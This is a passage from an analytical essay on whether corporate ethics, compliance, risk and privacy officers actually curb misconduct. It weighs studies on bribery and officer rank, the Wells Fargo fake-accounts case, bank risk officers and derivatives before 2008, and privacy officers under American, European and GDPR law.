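András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) follows this process in a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency adopted a formal budgeting procedure largely for show, while its leaders kept dividing the money as they saw fit. The leaders undermined this arrangement when they hired people trained to produce the required paperwork, because these recruits believed in the procedure. As the recruits gained numbers and influence, the agency began to use the procedure to set actual budgets.

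An ethics officer hired for appearances could also gain influence that the company did not intend to give her. Suppose a company hires a former prosecutor because her name will look good to investors. She spends two years collecting complaints about one sales region. When a new chief executive arrives and asks what he should worry about, she is the only person with a documented answer.

A leader can also start enforcing a rule that has been neglected. In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), the sociologist Tim Hallett describes an American elementary school where teachers had long had considerable freedom despite official accountability policies. When a new principal enforced the policies, the teachers, whose routines and sense of competence had developed under the old arrangement, were distressed and resisted. Enforcing a neglected policy is therefore hard on people who are used to working without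 it, which helps explain why an executive with only a mild interest in ethics might not do so.

Both are single cases that researchers wrote about because something changed. They show that a ceremonial structure can become real, but not how often this happens. Tilcsik's agency also had enough recruits for them to gain influence over budgets. An ethics officer who works alone and spends a tenth of her time on the subject has much less chance of gaining such influence.

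Companies' own answers are not a reliable guide to whether their programs have become integrated. In a later survey of large American businesses, reported in the Journal of Accountancy, close to three-quarters of respondents said that their organizations used ethical criteria in appraisals, promotions or pay. Only 13 percent of Australian companies included compliance with the Trade Practices Act among employees' performance indicators. Part of the gap must come from asking about ethics in general instead of one law, and "using ethical criteria" could mean anything from withholding a promotion to ticking a box.

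Personnel records would be more informative than an ethics officer's answers to a questionnaire. Suppose a company confirms 40 similarly serious violations of its sales code in a year, half by its best sellers and half by its worst. If it dismisses 15 of the 20 poor sellers but only three of the 20 good ones, its managers are still putting sales ahead of the code. If it treats both groups about the same, the program has influenced decisions that cost the company money.

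## Compliance chiefs and their rank, independence and pay

A compliance chief who wants the company's best salesman dismissed needs the head of sales to agree, or someone more senior to insist. She would presumably have a better chance as a senior executive than as a manager three levels down. The Sentencing Guidelines reflected this assumption when they called for someone from a company's high-level personnel to be in charge of compliance. But rank may also bring her closer to the people she is meant to restrain, and stock awards may give her a share in the profits they generate.

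### Senior compliance chiefs and bribery

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act bars American companies from bribing foreign officials. In *To control or to compromise?*, Liu, Xu and Liu (2021) found that companies were more likely to violate the Act when their compliance chief held a higher position in management. In their view, promoting the chief leads to "compromise" instead of "control" because it makes more aggressive compliance policies easier to adopt. Companies with prominent compliance chiefs also paid their auditors more, even when there was no violation, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that auditors recognized the risk in the promotion.

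The causation could easily run the other way. A company that sells turbines to state utilities in countries where officials expect bribes has more opportunities to pay bribes and more reason to give its compliance chief a high rank. Suppose 100 companies work in risky markets, where 10 percent pay bribes, and 100 work in safe ones, where 1 percent do. If 60 of the first group and 20 of the second have a senior compliance chief, about 7.8 percent of companies with a senior chief will pay bribes, against 4 percent of the others. Having a senior chief would appear to nearly double the rate of bribery, even though the chief's rank has no effect on anyone's conduct in this example.

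The result on audit fees fits this explanation at least as well. Auditors charge more for difficult work, and a company with subsidiaries in corrupt countries is difficult to audit whether or not it has paid a bribe. We could conclude that auditors were reacting to the promotion itself only if fees rose after it at companies whose foreign business had stayed the same.

A powerful compliance chief may also find more bribes. If she can investigate without the regional manager's permission, and the company reports her findings in the hope of lenient treatment, known violations will rise even as bribery falls. Chandler's counts of reported ethics transgressions had the same weakness as a measure of misconduct.

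The dates of the bribes would help settle this. Prosecutors often bring a case years after the payments, so a company may promote its compliance chief after the bribery has started but before it becomes public. Compromise is a plausible explanation only if the bribes began after the promotion. Without those dates, the finding is weak evidence that high rank does harm, but it is a good reason not to treat rank as proof that a company is free of bribery.

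### The argument over the general counsel

In many companies the compliance chief reports to the general counsel, the company's top lawyer, or one person holds both jobs. Critics see a conflict of interest. Suppose a hospital billing clerk reports that the hospital has overcharged Medicare for three years. A compliance officer should want to find every wrong bill and repay the money. The general counsel has to defend the hospital, and may prefer a narrow inquiry that produces few documents a plaintiff could use. If the compliance officer reports to the general counsel, the general counsel's view will probably prevail, and the board may never hear the compliance officer's.

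The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services investigates fraud against Medicare. In its 2023 guidance for the health industry, the office advises that the compliance officer should not lead or report to the legal or finance department.

Benjamin Heineman, a former general counsel of General Electric, argued against separating the two roles in a 2010 essay, "Don't Divorce the GC and Compliance Officer," which *The Domains of Corporate Counsel in an Era of Compliance* cites. The chief executive usually listens to the general counsel already. A separate compliance chief could be entirely independent and still learn about a new sales scheme well after everyone else.

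Khanna (2018), in *An Analysis of Internal Governance and the Role of the General Counsel*, reviews research on what prevents and exposes corporate wrongdoing. He accepts that independence often helps, but argues that some employees may be more reluctant to talk to a separate compliance chief than to the general counsel. This is plausible because a manager who asks a lawyer to review a contract may mention an odd payment in passing, while going to the compliance office can feel like admitting wrongdoing. Separating the two jobs could therefore increase wrongdoing, although Khanna thinks companies could reduce the problem by designing them carefully. He doesn't conclude which arrangement is better and calls for more evidence.

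### Informed insiders and independent outsiders

The evidence is better on a related question, whether the top lawyer should also be the corporate secretary, the officer who prepares the board's agenda and papers. A lawyer with both jobs knows the company's legal risks well but also decides how to describe her own handling of them to the directors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused a former Apple general counsel, who was also the corporate secretary, of falsifying documents to hide the backdating of stock options, and she settled for $2.2 million.

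Aier, Hopkins and Shirley, in *Independent or Informed?*, compared companies that combined the jobs with companies that did not, using nearly 20,000 yearly observations, 80 percent of which had the jobs combined. Companies with a combined role were 11 percentage points less likely to face a regulatory violation and 4 points less likely to face a shareholder lawsuit. After the researchers adjusted for size, industry and other differences, the gap in violations was no longer statistically significant, but the gaps in lawsuits and penalties were significant. The gap in penalties also lost significance when they matched each company with similar ones.

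They then followed companies that changed their arrangements. Violations became less likely and penalties smaller in the three years after companies combined the jobs, but neither changed consistently after companies separated them. If separation protected companies, those that separated the jobs should have improved. But only 57 companies did so, against 105 that combined them, so the analysis could have missed a modest benefit.

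The advantage of a combined role appeared only at companies where outside directors made up an above-median share of the board. This suggests that a well-informed insider is most useful when the people she reports to are independent, but the evidence is weaker than Aier and colleagues imply. Even at those companies, the estimate for violations was only 1.5 times its standard error, short of the usual threshold of about two. Also, a significant result in one group but not the other does not show that the groups differ.

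A corporate monitor is more independent than any employee, because the monitor is an outsider whom a company accepts as part of a settlement with the government and cannot simply dismiss. Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, in *Out of Site Out of Mind*, found 18 to 25 percent fewer violations while a monitor was on site, but the improvement did not last after the monitor left. Companies with worse offenses were more likely to get a monitor, so part of the fall could be an ordinary recovery from a bad period. But such a recovery would not normally reverse when the monitor left, which makes a real effect more likely. The threat of renewed prosecution may also have reduced violations, since it often ends at about the same time.

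### Lawyers who own stock

A gatekeeper is someone in a position to stop misconduct, for example by refusing to approve a transaction. Lawyers with executive rank are gatekeepers, but their colleagues also expect them to help close deals.

Morse, Wang and Wu (2016) studied American companies that hired lawyers into executive positions. In a difference-in-differences comparison, these hires were associated with about half as many compliance breaches. Large equity awards offset much of the lawyers' value as monitors. Companies that hire executive lawyers may also be improving compliance in other ways, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that seniority itself compromises lawyers as monitors.

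In *Corporate General Counsel and Financial Reporting Quality*, Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam (2015) used a cruder measure, whether the general counsel was among the company's five best-paid officers. They concluded that highly paid general counsels strayed "to some extent" from their role as gatekeepers. Yet Aier and colleagues say that research on such lawyers typically finds they make companies more cautious. A place among the top five reflects both influence and money, which may have opposite effects.

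Stock can weaken a gatekeeper even if she is honest and expects to be caught. Suppose a general counsel holds $4 million of her company's shares, and a doubtful sales practice has a nine-in-ten chance of raising the share price by 5 percent and a one-in-ten chance of causing a scandal that lowers it by 30 percent:

expected change = 0.9 × 5% − 0.1 × 30% = +1.5%

She gains $60,000 on average if she lets the practice continue, and more if she can sell before the scandal breaks. This calculation leaves out the customers' losses. If the chance of a scandal were one in five, the expected change would be −2 percent, and her shares would give her a reason to stop the practice. Stock makes her care about misconduct roughly as much as shareholders do, which is too little when other people bear most of the harm.

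Armour, Gordon and Min make a similar argument about directors, whose stock pay may draw their attention from compliance to matters that will soon raise the share price. Their examples of harm to outsiders include BP's oil spills. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of the Chief Legal Officer in Corporate Governance* (2016) adds that performance pay aligns the top lawyer's interests with those of the chief executive and finance chief, the two people she may most need to oppose. Black and colleagues' results on sustainability officers' pay are consistent with these arguments.

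Avci and Seyhun suggest in "Why Don't General Counsels Stop Corporate Crime?" that general counsels are ineffective in a compliance role, according to Friedman (2016) in *Can GCs Perform a Compliance Role and Act as Strategic Advisors?* They examined 131 settlements of securities fraud lawsuits between 1996 and 2014. But any gatekeeper had already failed in these cases, so the sample would exclude frauds that a general counsel prevented.

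### Compliance chiefs by order of the SEC

Since October 2004, investment advisers registered with the SEC have had to name a chief compliance officer, adopt written policies and review them every year. They need not hire anyone new for the role. At a firm of five people, the founder who picks the stocks may also be the compliance chief, which leaves her checking her own decisions.

Nicodemus, the editor of the trade magazine Compliance Week, calls chief compliance officers who exist only on paper "ghost CCOs." He warns that firms with one may overlook violations of securities law and then face harsher penalties from the SEC.

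The rule applied to all registered advisers at once, during a wave of investigations into mutual fund trading, so a fair test would need the same kind of comparison group that the Dodd-Frank studies used. It should also separate firms that hired a full-time officer from firms that gave the title to an owner, because the rule might work well in one group and have no effect in the other.

### Wells Fargo's risk chief and the branches

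Branch employees at Wells Fargo sold customers products they did not need and opened some accounts without permission. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for such practices between January 2011 and March 2016. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which its independent directors produced with a law firm, draws on 100 interviews and describes what the people in charge of risk and compliance did in those years.

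The chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, had also been responsible for compliance since about 2007. He reported to the chief executive, not the general counsel, and could take problems to the board. On paper he had the rank and independence that reformers recommend, but he had no "line authority or directive power" over the bank's businesses. The risk officer inside the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, reported to the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, and had only a secondary, "dotted-line" relationship with the central risk department.

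The division's managers called their sales targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. Employees could see every day how they ranked. In 2005, customers put more than a token sum into about 90 percent of new checking and savings accounts. In 2012 the share was below 80 percent, a sign that many people had not wanted the accounts.

Loughlin was worried about sales pressure by 2012. That September he called the division before the bank's risk management committee and asked in writing whether its targets led to high staff turnover and poor sales. The division gave a presentation full of jargon, with few figures, and dismissed some of his questions. A week later he spoke at a meeting of West Coast managers, two of whom complained to him about the pressure. A regional leader had invited him, and Tolstedt then told that leader to stop talking to Loughlin.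 Loughlin told the leader that the instruction was "ridiculous," but he had no power to cancel it.

In October the division's planning chief wrote to Loughlin that high goals increase cheating. Loughlin replied by suggesting targets based on revenue instead of the number of products sold, and ended with "Just thinking out loud." He asked the division's head of human resources to speak to the committee about turnover, but postponed the presentation after Tolstedt objected. The presentation the following June showed that 42 percent of branch and call center staff had left in 2012.

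Loughlin reported sales practices to the board as a significant risk in early 2014, after dismissals in Los Angeles and a newspaper investigation. That April he learned that the division had dismissed about 1,000 people for sales violations in 2013. Another senior risk executive already knew that the division dismissed about 1,000 people a year for such violations, and thought the number was low for its size. In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked for the division's total but heard about only 230 dismissals. The directors learned the full figure in September 2016 from the bank's settlements with the authorities.

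The legal department did no better. Its employment lawyers understood the misconduct and tried to address it, but the department as a whole focused on individual cases and the bank's exposure to lawsuits, and did not fully consider whether the cases formed a pattern of illegal conduct. Critics of combining the legal and compliance jobs would predict this. However, Wells Fargo had already placed compliance outside the legal department, and this did not help an officer who depended on the sales division for information and cooperation.

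Loughlin waited more than a year to use the access he had, so lack of authority is only part of the explanation. In his self-review for 2013 he wrote, "I should have pushed harder." The chief executive, John Stumpf, believed in the sales model and admired Tolstedt, so even if Loughlin had had formal power to stop the sales campaigns, Stumpf might have overruled him once she appealed.

The directors had an interest in blaming the bank's structure and executives who had left. They published their findings two weeks before shareholders voted on whether to keep them, and Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) dismisses the investigation as only nominally independent. Tolstedt declined an interview on her lawyers' advice. Still, the directors criticized themselves for centralizing risk management too late,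 and emails from the time support much of their account of Loughlin's dealings with the division.

Wells Fargo moved 4,100 risk employees from its businesses to the central risk department in 2016 and planned to move 1,100 more in 2017. It also abolished product sales goals in its branches. The directors concluded that a strong central risk function manages risk best, but the bank's own figures suggest that the sales goals mattered at least as much. Allegations of sales misconduct peaked at the end of 2013 and then fell, and the share of new accounts with money in them had passed 95 percent by 2016. Much of that improvement came after the bank slowed the growth of its sales targets and newspapers began to ask questions, while the branches' risk officer still reported to the head of the branches.

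## Bank risk officers and the growth of risky derivatives

Wells Fargo's risk chief wanted less sales pressure in the branches but could not get it. A risk officer who does have influence might use it to increase risk. Three sociologists argue that this happened at large American banks before the 2008 financial crisis, and their evidence comes from derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or whether a company repays its debts. A bank can use one to protect itself against a loss or to bet that the loss won't happen.

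### Newer and older derivatives

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) examined the derivatives that 157 of the largest American banks held between 1995 and 2010. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds, which were credit derivatives, swaps and options that the two parties negotiate privately. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which have traded in American markets for much longer.

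The comparison with older derivatives rules out some simple explanations, such as that banks with risk officers were just growing faster. A bank that doubles in size will probably need more interest-rate futures as well as more credit derivatives, so faster growth should have increased holdings of both.

The University of Toronto, where Pernell then worked, also cites JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, whose holdings of credit derivatives rose quickly after they appointed risk officers. These examples add little evidence that the officers caused the increase, because holdings rose sharply across the industry in those years.

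How much harm the extra derivatives did is also uncertain. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, argues that losses on mortgage-related derivatives were small compared with other losses in the crisis, and that some large banks used these derivatives to reduce their risk. Pernell and colleagues found a change in banks' decisions, but they measured holdings rather than losses, which leaves open whether the banks became more likely to fail.

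### Risk managers who promised returns

One of their two explanations is that risk officers were trying to maximize risk-adjusted returns, meaning the profit a bank earns for the amount of risk it takes, rather than safety. Risk managers became important in the 1980s, when banks went through one crisis after another. They lost influence in the 1990s, because the economy was booming and few executives worried about a catastrophe. To show that they were still useful, they began to present themselves as able to raise profits.

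Suppose a bank can choose between two contracts. It expects to earn $10 million from the first and could lose $50 million in a bad year. It expects to earn $30 million from the second and could lose $100 million. An officer who wants to limit losses will choose the first, but one who wants the most profit per dollar at risk will choose the second, which earns 30 cents instead of 20, even though the bank could lose twice as much.

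The calculation also depends on the estimated loss in a bad year. If the second contract could really lose $300 million, it earns only 10 cents per dollar at risk and is the worse choice by either standard. Estimates for new kinds of derivatives were especially doubtful because nobody had seen how they would perform in a crisis.

The same aim changes how an officer sees a safety margin. If a bank's limit is $500 million of possible losses and its current positions could lose $300 million, a cautious officer will welcome the remaining $200 million as a cushion. According to the American Sociological Association, Pernell says risk officers came to believe that such a cushion did not serve shareholders, and saw derivatives as tools for raising risk to the permitted limit.

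After Enron and the other corporate scandals of the early 2000s, the federal government adopted laws and regulations meant to restrain risk. Many banks promoted their risk experts to executive positions to show that they were complying. These promotions gave more influence to people who had spent a decade learning to sell themselves as a source of profit.

Sociologists had found a different pattern in other professions. Compliance experts often exaggerate what the law requires, because a frightened employer gives them more staff and authority. *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin 2016), an earlier version of the research, argues that risk experts instead strengthened their position by marketing compliance as a way to maximize risk-adjusted returns. Both professions sought to advance themselves, but the risk experts did so by encouraging the activity that the government wanted to restrain.

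*Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of risk officers in banking, found that some wanted to be an influential expert voice in major decisions, while others wanted to build risk measurement into how the bank judged performance. The second kind is closer to the officers Pernell and colleagues describe. If officers' professional goals caused the growth in risky derivatives, that growth should have been greatest at banks with the second kind of officer. Researchers could check this from officers' careers and training.

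### Managers who stopped checking

The second explanation is that other managers become less cautious once a bank has a chief risk officer, which could happen even if she does nothing and does not want more risk. Before the appointment, the head of a trading desk might turn down a contract he does not understand because he knows nobody else will catch the mistake. Afterward, he may assume that she would have objected if the contract were dangerous, even though she may never have seen it. Pernell and colleagues call this "organizational licensing," after the moral licensing that psychologists describe.

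This differs slightly from moral licensing, in which the person who does a good deed then behaves less carefully. Here the chief executive appoints the risk officer, and the trading manager becomes less careful. The manager may feel that the bank has proved its good character, but he may also simply think that risk is now someone else's job. Making desk heads answer for their own losses could correct the belief that risk is someone else's job, but it would do less about the feeling that the bank has already behaved well.

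Both explanations predict that risky derivatives will grow after an appointment, so the main finding doesn't show which is right. The result for older derivatives slightly favors the professional-goals explanation. Managers who had stopped worrying might have taken more risk of every kind, whereas risk officers had a particular reason to favor the newer contracts. But traders who had stopped worrying might well have chosen the newer contracts too, in search of profit.

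Canada is a problem for the licensing explanation because many Canadian banks appointed chief risk officers before the crisis, yet had far less trouble with derivatives than American banks did. If a visible appointment is enough to make managers careless, it should have made Canadian managers careless too. Pernell suggests that Canadian risk officers may have had different goals, or that chief executives and large investors controlled them better. Stricter bank regulation could also be the reason, in which case the Canadian example is little help in judging either explanation.

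UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), a notice of a talk by Dobbin, reports that large institutional investors and chief executives with large shareholdings held back the use of derivatives in the United States. However, other research on American banks, described below, found higher risk where institutions owned more of the shares.

Records from the committees that approve new products would be better evidence. If risk officers proposed higher limits on credit derivatives, their goals mattered. If the limits stayed the same but desk heads rejected fewer trades, licensing is more likely.

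### Whether the plan came before the officer

A bank might also hire a risk officer because it plans to expand in derivatives. Suppose its directors decide in January to build a credit derivatives business. They appoint a chief risk officer in March because someone has to estimate the risks and supervisors will ask who is in charge. By the next year, the bank's holdings have tripled. The January decision led to both the appointment and the increase.

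Comparing the bank with its own past would not solve this problem, because the plan is new. The comparison with futures would not solve it either, because the directors planned to expand only the newer business.

The timing of the new laws slightly strengthens the case that the appointments affected derivatives trading, because a bank that promotes its risk manager in response to them is less likely to be doing so as part of a trading plan. But banks still chose whether to respond, and those with plans for derivatives may have had the most reason to. When Dodd-Frank later forced a few banks to appoint risk officers, Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant effect on derivatives trading, though with only four such banks they could easily have missed one.

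Some appointments would have biased the result the other way. *Everyone loves a chief risk officer*, a trade press article, describes JPMorgan and Citigroup hiring new risk chiefs after the industry's losses on subprime mortgages. Banks are usually cutting risk after such losses anyway, so a new officer will appear to reduce it more than she does.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) measured the strength of risk management at 72 large American banks. Banks that traded more derivatives relative to their size tended to have stronger risk management a year later, as one would expect if derivatives trading creates a need for risk officers. But when they compared each bank with itself over time, banks that expanded their trading did not usually go on to strengthen their risk management. This counts somewhat against the idea that the trading came first, although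 the data cover only past trading and do not show what banks were planning.

### Stronger risk management and smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli's main result points in the opposite direction from Pernell's. They used company filings for 1994 to 2009 to give each bank a yearly score based on six questions. Four were about the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were about the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent directors had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee.

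They combined the answers with a statistical method that gives the most weight to features that tend to occur together, so they did not have to decide which features mattered most. They left stock awards out of the pay comparison because an officer with a lot of stock might not want to restrain the traders.

The pay measure is rough because companies have to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, and most risk officers were not among them. For officers whose pay was not disclosed, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed pay just below that of the fifth-highest-paid executive. At banks without a risk officer, they used the finance chief's pay if it was available. They argue that this makes a benefit harder to detect, since the true pay was probably lower.

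Banks with stronger risk management before the crisis did better in 2007 and 2008. A bank with a risk management score one standard deviation higher, about the gap between Bank of America and the higher-scoring SunTrust, had 10.64 percent lower tail risk. The published figures imply that its share price fell by an average of about 6.9 percent on its worst trading days, instead of 7.7 percent. Higher-scoring banks also had fewer bad loans and better stock returns. The same difference in score went with 89 percent higher profits relative to assets, but this was only about half a percentage point of assets because profits were so low during the crisis.

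Over the full period from 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score was associated with 5.4 to 13.2 percent lower tail risk. The larger figure comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the influence of any lasting tendency to be careful or reckless. The main results also held when the researchers added ten investment firms, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns.

Such lasting tendencies seem to exist. Banks with high tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the next eleven years than other banks, and they did not strengthen it any faster. This suggests some banks keep the same approach to risk even after it has cost them money.

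A bank's leaders may also become more cautious, and so strengthen its risk management and cut its risks at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli say this probably explains part of their result. They tried to isolate the effect of risk management with changes at other similar-sized banks, the instrument whose weakness came up earlier. The estimates still favored strong risk management, but those for tail risk were significant only at the 10 percent level.

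It is also unclear which part of the score mattered. When Ellul and Yerramilli's final version separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board committee, lower tail risk in the crisis was associated mainly with the committee, and higher profits with the officer's pay. Their earlier version (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) had found lower risk in the crisis where the officer was well paid, and no significant link with the committee. The two versions used different data and measures of risk, but the change in results still makes them a poor basis for deciding whether to strengthen the officer's role or the board's. Over the longer period, neither part alone predicted tail risk when the final version compared each bank with itself.

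Keys and colleagues, whom Ellul and Yerramilli cite, found that borrowers defaulted less often on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay. This separately supports the view that risk officers matter, and because the finding is based on loan defaults, it does not depend on investors' opinions of a bank.

### Having the post and having power

The two studies might conflict because they measured different things. Pernell and colleagues looked at whether a bank had a chief risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli also looked at how important the officer was. In Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, 40 percent of banks had a risk officer or someone equivalent in 1994, and all did by 2008, so by then any difference in the banks' scores had to come from rank, pay and the board committee.

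A risk officer without power may be unable to prevent harm she foresees. David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, tried to warn senior management about subprime and other risky loans before the crisis, but could not restrain them. Appointing such an officer might even be worse than appointing none, if other managers take less care because they think someone is controlling the risks.

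This reconciliation works well if licensing is the cause, but badly if the cause is the officers' professional goals. Pernell says that banks gave their new risk officers "a lot more power," and that the officers used it to promote derivatives. If so, giving officers more power should have made banks riskier, but Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with higher-ranking and better-paid risk officers were safer. The effect of an officer's power should depend on whether she wants fewer losses or higher returns, which neither study measured.

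The studies also looked at different outcomes. A bank could have held many more credit derivatives and still lost less than its competitors, because it used some of them as protection or managed them well. JPMorgan, one of the university's examples of rapid growth in derivatives, also had one of the highest risk management scores before the crisis, 1.178 against an average of about 0.67. A bank with a capable risk officer may reasonably decide to trade more.

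Ellul and Yerramilli's results on derivatives are consistent with this. In the 2010 version of their paper, they reported that banks with strong risk management traded fewer derivatives during the crisis. In the final version, the relationship was no longer significant after they accounted for the very largest banks' disproportionate share of the trading, so they have no firm evidence that strong risk management restrained it. Their figures also do not separate newer contracts from older ones.

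Wells Fargo had the highest index score of the 72 banks before the crisis, 1.272. In the years that followed, its risk chief had to ask the head of the branches for information about false accounts and was put off. The index records an officer's rank and pay but not whether she can overrule the head of a business line, and it was designed to explain financial losses, not the mistreatment of customers.

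Another measure of a risk officer's power is whom the officer reports to. In a 2012 study of American banks in the crisis, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had less negative stock returns and a higher return on equity than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance. A risk officer who reports to the board can warn directors about a dangerous position even if the chief executive likes the profits. But a board that asked for such reports before the crisis was probably already paying attention to risk, so the reporting line may explain only part of the difference.

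Pernell reports that risk officers have largely turned away from risky derivatives since the crisis but still aim to maximize risk-adjusted returns. The next large bank failure had a more ordinary cause. Silicon Valley Bank, which had $212 billion in assets, suffered a run after rising interest rates reduced the value of its investments. It had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, according to Banking Dive. An officer would have had to persuade the bank to sell investments at a loss or pay for protection against higher rates, and one failed bank is not enough evidence to tell whether she would have succeeded.

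## Privacy officers under vague and detailed law

Privacy officers often have to tell colleagues that a product would be unfair to its users, which is hard to measure and may not clearly break any law. Even so, Bamberger and Mulligan (2013), in *Privacy in Europe*, reported that privacy officers at the leading companies they studied had the most influence in the United States and Germany, where companies had to work out for themselves much of what the law required. Officers had less influence in Spain and France, where regulators concentrated on formal registration and reporting.

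### Why uncertainty can help an officer

Vague law did not always lead companies to put senior executives in charge of privacy. In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith studied seven American companies and found that executives left privacy to middle managers, who dealt with problems as they came up. Some companies had no policy on important questions, and others ignored the policies they had. Smith blamed the ambiguous law and recommended uniform principles and a government board to enforce them. Congress passed no general privacy law, yet when Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed leading American privacy officers more than a decade later, they found that the officers were in senior management and had substantial staffs.

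An active regulator and public exposure seem to have made the difference. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, turned its attention to personal data in the mid-1990s. Forty-five states passed laws requiring companies to tell people when their data had leaked, and journalists and campaigners took up the cases. A company could now follow every specific privacy statute and still be accused of treating its customers unfairly.

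Suppose a running app wants to sell its users' locations to advertisers. If the law lists ten steps, such as a notice and a consent box, a junior lawyer can complete them and the sale goes ahead. If the law only forbids unfair practices, somebody has to predict whether users would be surprised and whether the regulator would take their side. The American officers spent about half their time with government, campaigners and other privacy officers, which helped them make such predictions. Executives who could not make these predictions tended to defer to the officers. For example, one officer's bosses asked for "a wonderful privacy program" and left the officer to decide what that meant.

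The officers used this deference to get involved in products early. One American company had 20 people working only on privacy and another 300 responsible for it in the business units. At a German company, teams got money for new software only if the privacy staff approved. An officer who can hold up a budget can change what the firm does, but the interviews do not show how often the privacy staff used that power or what happened to the software.

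A legal duty to appoint a privacy officer was not enough to give officers authority. German law had long required one at any company where at least ten people processed personal data by computer, but the authorities rarely enforced the rule, and one officer guessed that more than half of companies had not appointed anyone. Officers at the leading firms gained authority later, after scandals and new laws that made companies disclose data breaches. Vague law therefore probably strengthens an officer only when the company also fears exposure. Edelman's theory that companies respond to vague law by creating offices for show assumes weak enforcement, so it could fit American companies in 1994 without contradicting what Bamberger and Mulligan found.

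Spain had a powerful regulator and large fines, but privacy officers there thought nobody could comply fully. One company's dashboard showed 82 percent compliance, and the company accepted the other 18 percent as a risk. Another officer said businesses with ten million customers paid fines "like a tax." A company that expects a fine whatever it does has little reason to change a product on its privacy officer's advice.

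Strict regulation seemed to help sustainability officers in Kanashiro and Rivera's study of toxic releases. The difference between them and the Spanish privacy officers may lie in what the rules cover. A limit on zinc applies to what a plant discharges, while much of the Spanish officers' work concerned registrations, lists of security measures and authorizations to send data abroad, all of which a company can complete without changing its product.

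The contrast between vague and detailed law is only approximate, because German privacy law was more detailed than American law. Bamberger and Mulligan group the two countries together because German regulators mostly gave advice, which left companies to interpret the rules. But Germany's works councils, elected bodies with a say over how employers monitor staff, also gave privacy officers an ally that their Spanish counterparts lacked. Four countries are too few to separate these causes. Even within Spain, under the same law, technology companies did more than others to bring privacy into their business units.

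### Leading officers and ordinary engineers

Bamberger and Mulligan found the privacy officers they interviewed by asking academics, lawyers, regulators, campaigners and journalists to name the field's leaders. Most of the people named worked at large companies. The 2013 article drew on more than sixty interviews, and the total later reached almost one hundred in five countries, according to Mulligan and Bamberger's *The Modern Privacy Function*. They say they did not intend the answers to apply to firms in general.

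An ignored officer would rarely appear on such a list, so the interviews show what a strong officer can do but not how many companies have one. This problem affects the comparison between countries less, because the researchers looked for leading officers in each country. Even Spain's leading officers had small staffs and weak connections to the board.

The officers were also describing their own importance, and people whose authority rests on the law being uncertain have some reason to stress that uncertainty. Bamberger and Mulligan partly guarded against this by examining organization charts and internal documents. They also told Solove, a privacy law professor, that they had interviewed engineers and others at the same firms.

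Waldman (2018), in *Designing Without Privacy*, used interviews and fieldwork to study how engineers, designers and lawyers thought about privacy, and found that it rarely affected product design. Technologists tended to understand privacy narrowly, as giving users notice or keeping data secure, and the broader ideas of chief privacy officers did not spread through their companies. Waldman attributes this to the law, the way companies organize the work, and engineers' habits of thought.

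In *Digging deeper into privacy on the ground*, an article from the IAPP, the main professional association for privacy officers, Waldman describes engineers who agreed that privacy was important but had code to finish. "Other people do privacy," they told him. They resemble the trading manager who stops checking contracts once the bank has a chief risk officer. But the engineers may have been just as indifferent before the company had a privacy officer, and interviews after the fact cannot rule that out.

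In his later book *Industry Unbound*, Waldman writes that technology companies have spent millions of dollars and hired thousands of privacy professionals, lawyers and outside vendors. He argues that even the professionals themselves came to treat their checklists, records and ready-made reports as compliance. They may be doing this work sincerely but with little effect, which Bromley and Powell call means–ends decoupling.

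Bamberger and Mulligan's account and Waldman's could both be right, either about different companies, since Bamberger and Mulligan's sample consists of acknowledged leaders and Waldman's does not, or about the same company. If the firm with 320 people working on privacy has 64,000 employees, it has one privacy worker for every 200 employees. The privacy officer sees the large projects that come to her for review. An engineer makes dozens of smaller choices, such as how long a log keeps a user's location, and may never think to send them to anyone. Both could therefore be describing the company accurately if she said that privacy was part of product design and he said that it was not part of his job.

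A better test would choose companies at random instead of by reputation. Researchers would follow products from proposal to release and record each one's planned data collection before and after a privacy officer saw it. If officers usually saw a product only when it was nearly finished, their approval would mean much less than the German budget rule suggests.

### An officer with legal protection

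The General Data Protection Regulation is meant to make the privacy officer independent by law, instead of leaving that to the company. Article 37 requires a data protection officer at public bodies other than courts. It also requires one at organizations whose core business involves regular large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale handling of sensitive data, such as health records. The officer may be an employee or an outside contractor, and several organizations can share one.

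Article 38 of the GDPR requires an organization to involve its data protection officer in good time in everything that concerns personal data, and to give her the resources she needs. Nobody may instruct her on how to do her tasks, or dismiss or penalize her for doing them. She reports directly to the highest level of management, and may have other duties only if they create no conflict of interest. Article 39 lists her tasks, including advising the organization, monitoring its compliance, and cooperating with the regulator. An organization that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

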